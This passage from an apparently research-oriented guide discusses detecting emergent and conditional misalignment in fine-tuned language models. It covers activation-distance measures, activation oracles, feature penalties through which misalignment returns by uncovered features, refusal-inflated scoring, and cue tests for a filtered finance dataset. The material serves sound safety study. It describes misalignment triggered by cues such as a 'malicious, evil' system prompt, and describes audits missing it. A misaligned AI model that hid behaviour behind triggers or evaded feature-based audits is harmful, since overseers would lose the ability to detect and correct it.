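An exploratory post, *emergent misalignment evident in activations*, found a similar gap in two small Llama models trained on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. When 5% of the advice was bad, the activations were 28% of the way from those of a model trained only on good advice to those of one trained only on bad advice. Judges flagged few answers until all the advice was bad, although questions optimized to expose misalignment lowered that threshold to half. These questions often offered a choice between options, raised the stakes or invited the model to relax its standards. However, the distance between activations measures any kind of change, so some of it may reflect harmless differences in how the model discusses medicine.

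Other tools are meant to describe what has changed in a model. *Activation Oracles* trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, and tested them on models whose flawed data had been diluted with an equal amount of chat. The oracles scored at least 2 out of 5. The researchers considered this near the maximum, because five of the six models showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions. If cues could have brought out more misalignment, the true maximum was higher, and the score is weak evidence about whether the oracles can detect conditional misalignment.

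Some methods work only if there are misaligned answers to examine. Dupre la Tour and Mossing can find the features behind misbehavior without comparing the model to an earlier version, but they started from 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into short English descriptions, had the same limitation in a small audit of a Qwen model. The model gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time with its default system prompt and 2% without the part that named it as Qwen. Descriptions of randomly chosen answers became more person-like with the full prompt, but their harm ratings didn't change, because the sample included hardly any misaligned answers. When the auditor compared misaligned answers with aligned ones, the harm ratings separated them with an AUC of 0.81. Cues from the first step can supply the misaligned answers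 these methods need.

Activations can also help find those cues. Kwon and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice with the "malicious, evil" inoculation prompt. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. For many other system prompts t, the researchers calculated

similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

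Here h(q, t) is the activation at the last token before the model answers question q, and μ is its average over the training examples. This score had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate under each prompt, compared with 0.67 for a measure of how similar the prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. For the 14-billion-parameter models, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51. The comparison slightly favors the activations because the researchers chose the layer that gave the highest correlation.

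A developer could use the score to rank thousands of possible cues without generating any answers, then sample answers only for the top few. For a filtered model, μ would be the average over the flagged examples. Kwon and colleagues did not test this use.

Normal readings on known features don't prove that a model is clean. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified 20 features in a Llama model that could cause or reduce misalignment, then fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice with an added penalty:

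loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ (harmful change in each feature from the original model)²

The penalty does not apply to changes in the harmless direction. After one pass through the data, the strongest penalty cut the misalignment rate from 40% to 2.8%, although 12% of the answers were incoherent. In a test on six kinds of flawed data, the best settings reduced misalignment by up to 95%. But when training continued for more passes, misalignment gradually returned even with strong penalties.

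Further tests suggest that the misalignment came through features the penalty didn't cover. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the activations at the penalized layer with the original model's during generation. When they repeated their search, they found new features in that layer that could also steer the model towards misalignment. An auditor who checked only the original 20 features could have missed the problem.

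Unlike this method, filtering removes most of the examples that push the model towards misbehavior. But any that remain will keep pushing it that way, so a sensible stress test is to train the filtered model and the control for several more passes and repeat the cue test. If only the filtered model gets worse, some flawed examples probably remain in its training data.

### Step 4: Check that the model still learned its task

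A model that learned little from fine-tuning will show little misalignment, and scoring rules can make this hard to notice. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* gives refusals a perfect alignment score and leaves out incoherent answers and unrelated Python code. Under those rules, a model that refused every request would have a misalignment rate of zero. Developers should report the number of refusals, incoherent answers and code answers alongside the misalignment rate, especially when the cue asks for Python.

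Ustaomeroglu and Qu tracked refusals, incoherence, training loss, and each model's performance on its narrow task, which they measured on 30 to 100 held-out prompts. A strong penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average, but reduced performance on the narrow task by only 4%. The narrow task was to give bad advice, so the small drop shows that the penalty hadn't simply stopped the model from learning.

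A filtered model should keep the useful skill without the flaw. A coding model, for example, should still write working programs, with security holes no more common than in the control's code. Checking for the flaw directly can reveal problems that broad questions miss. Wang and colleagues repaired one copy of their insecure-code model with secure code and another with correct health advice. Both copies then had misalignment rates of 0.5% or less, but the one repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code.

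The filtered model should also match the control on a general test, such as the multi-turn conversation test in *Concept Influence*. One of Rosser and Lee's filtered models seemed to have lost an unwanted behavior only because it had largely failed to learn to act as an assistant.

### The 163 examples left in the finance mixture

Rosser and Lee's best filter, a language-model judge, left 163 pieces of risky financial advice among 5,837 ordinary conversations. The retrained model gave no misaligned answers out of 800, but the researchers report no test with cues. The standard question about how to make a quick buck is close to the subject of the flawed data, but the model answered it only 100 times, so the upper bound on the misalignment rate for that question is about 3%.

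Clarke and colleagues used the same financial advice, and their results suggest that 163 examples could teach a conditional behavior if something clearly set them apart. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 200 examples of this advice with the "malicious, evil" system prompt, at least 44% of its answers were misaligned in tests with that prompt. However, the prompt explicitly asks for malice, and Rosser and Lee's data contains nothing like it.

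The results without a special prompt are more reassuring. Training on a mixture of 1,500 pieces of the bad advice and 30,000 general examples produced misalignment rates of 3.4% to 6.4%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%. Bad advice made up 4.8% of that mixture, compared with 2.7% of Rosser and Lee's filtered data. One of the four system prompts in the test described the model as a financial advisor, but Clarke and colleagues averaged the results across all four, which could hide a rise under that prompt alone.

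To settle the matter for the finance mixture, someone could compare the unfiltered and filtered models with a control trained only on the 5,837 conversations that the judge kept. If the control repeated a few conversations to match the number of training steps, it would differ from the filtered model only in the 163 examples. The first step would be to read those examples, because if most of them concern pensions, for instance, pensions would make a better cue than money in general.

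The test could use 60 questions that don't ask for financial advice, each in a plain version, a version with a financial-advisor system prompt, and a version set in a conversation about money. Training three models on each dataset and having each model answer every version of every question 17 times would give 3,060 answers per dataset and version. That is enough to detect a misbehavior rate of 0.1%, unless the misbehavior occurs only on questions outside the set. The whole test would take 27,540 answers from nine models.

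A separate set of ordinary financial questions would show whether the 163 examples had taught the model to give risky advice. This test is probably more sensitive than one for broad misalignment, which is a side effect of training on risky financial advice. If the filtered model's financial advice is as sound as the control's, hidden misalignment is less likely, though still possible.

If the filtered model does worse than the control on either test, the developer could delete the examples the judge ranked next highest and train again. Deleting another 600 would remove at most about a tenth of the ordinary conversations, and probably many of the 163 if the judge had ranked them just below the cutoff.
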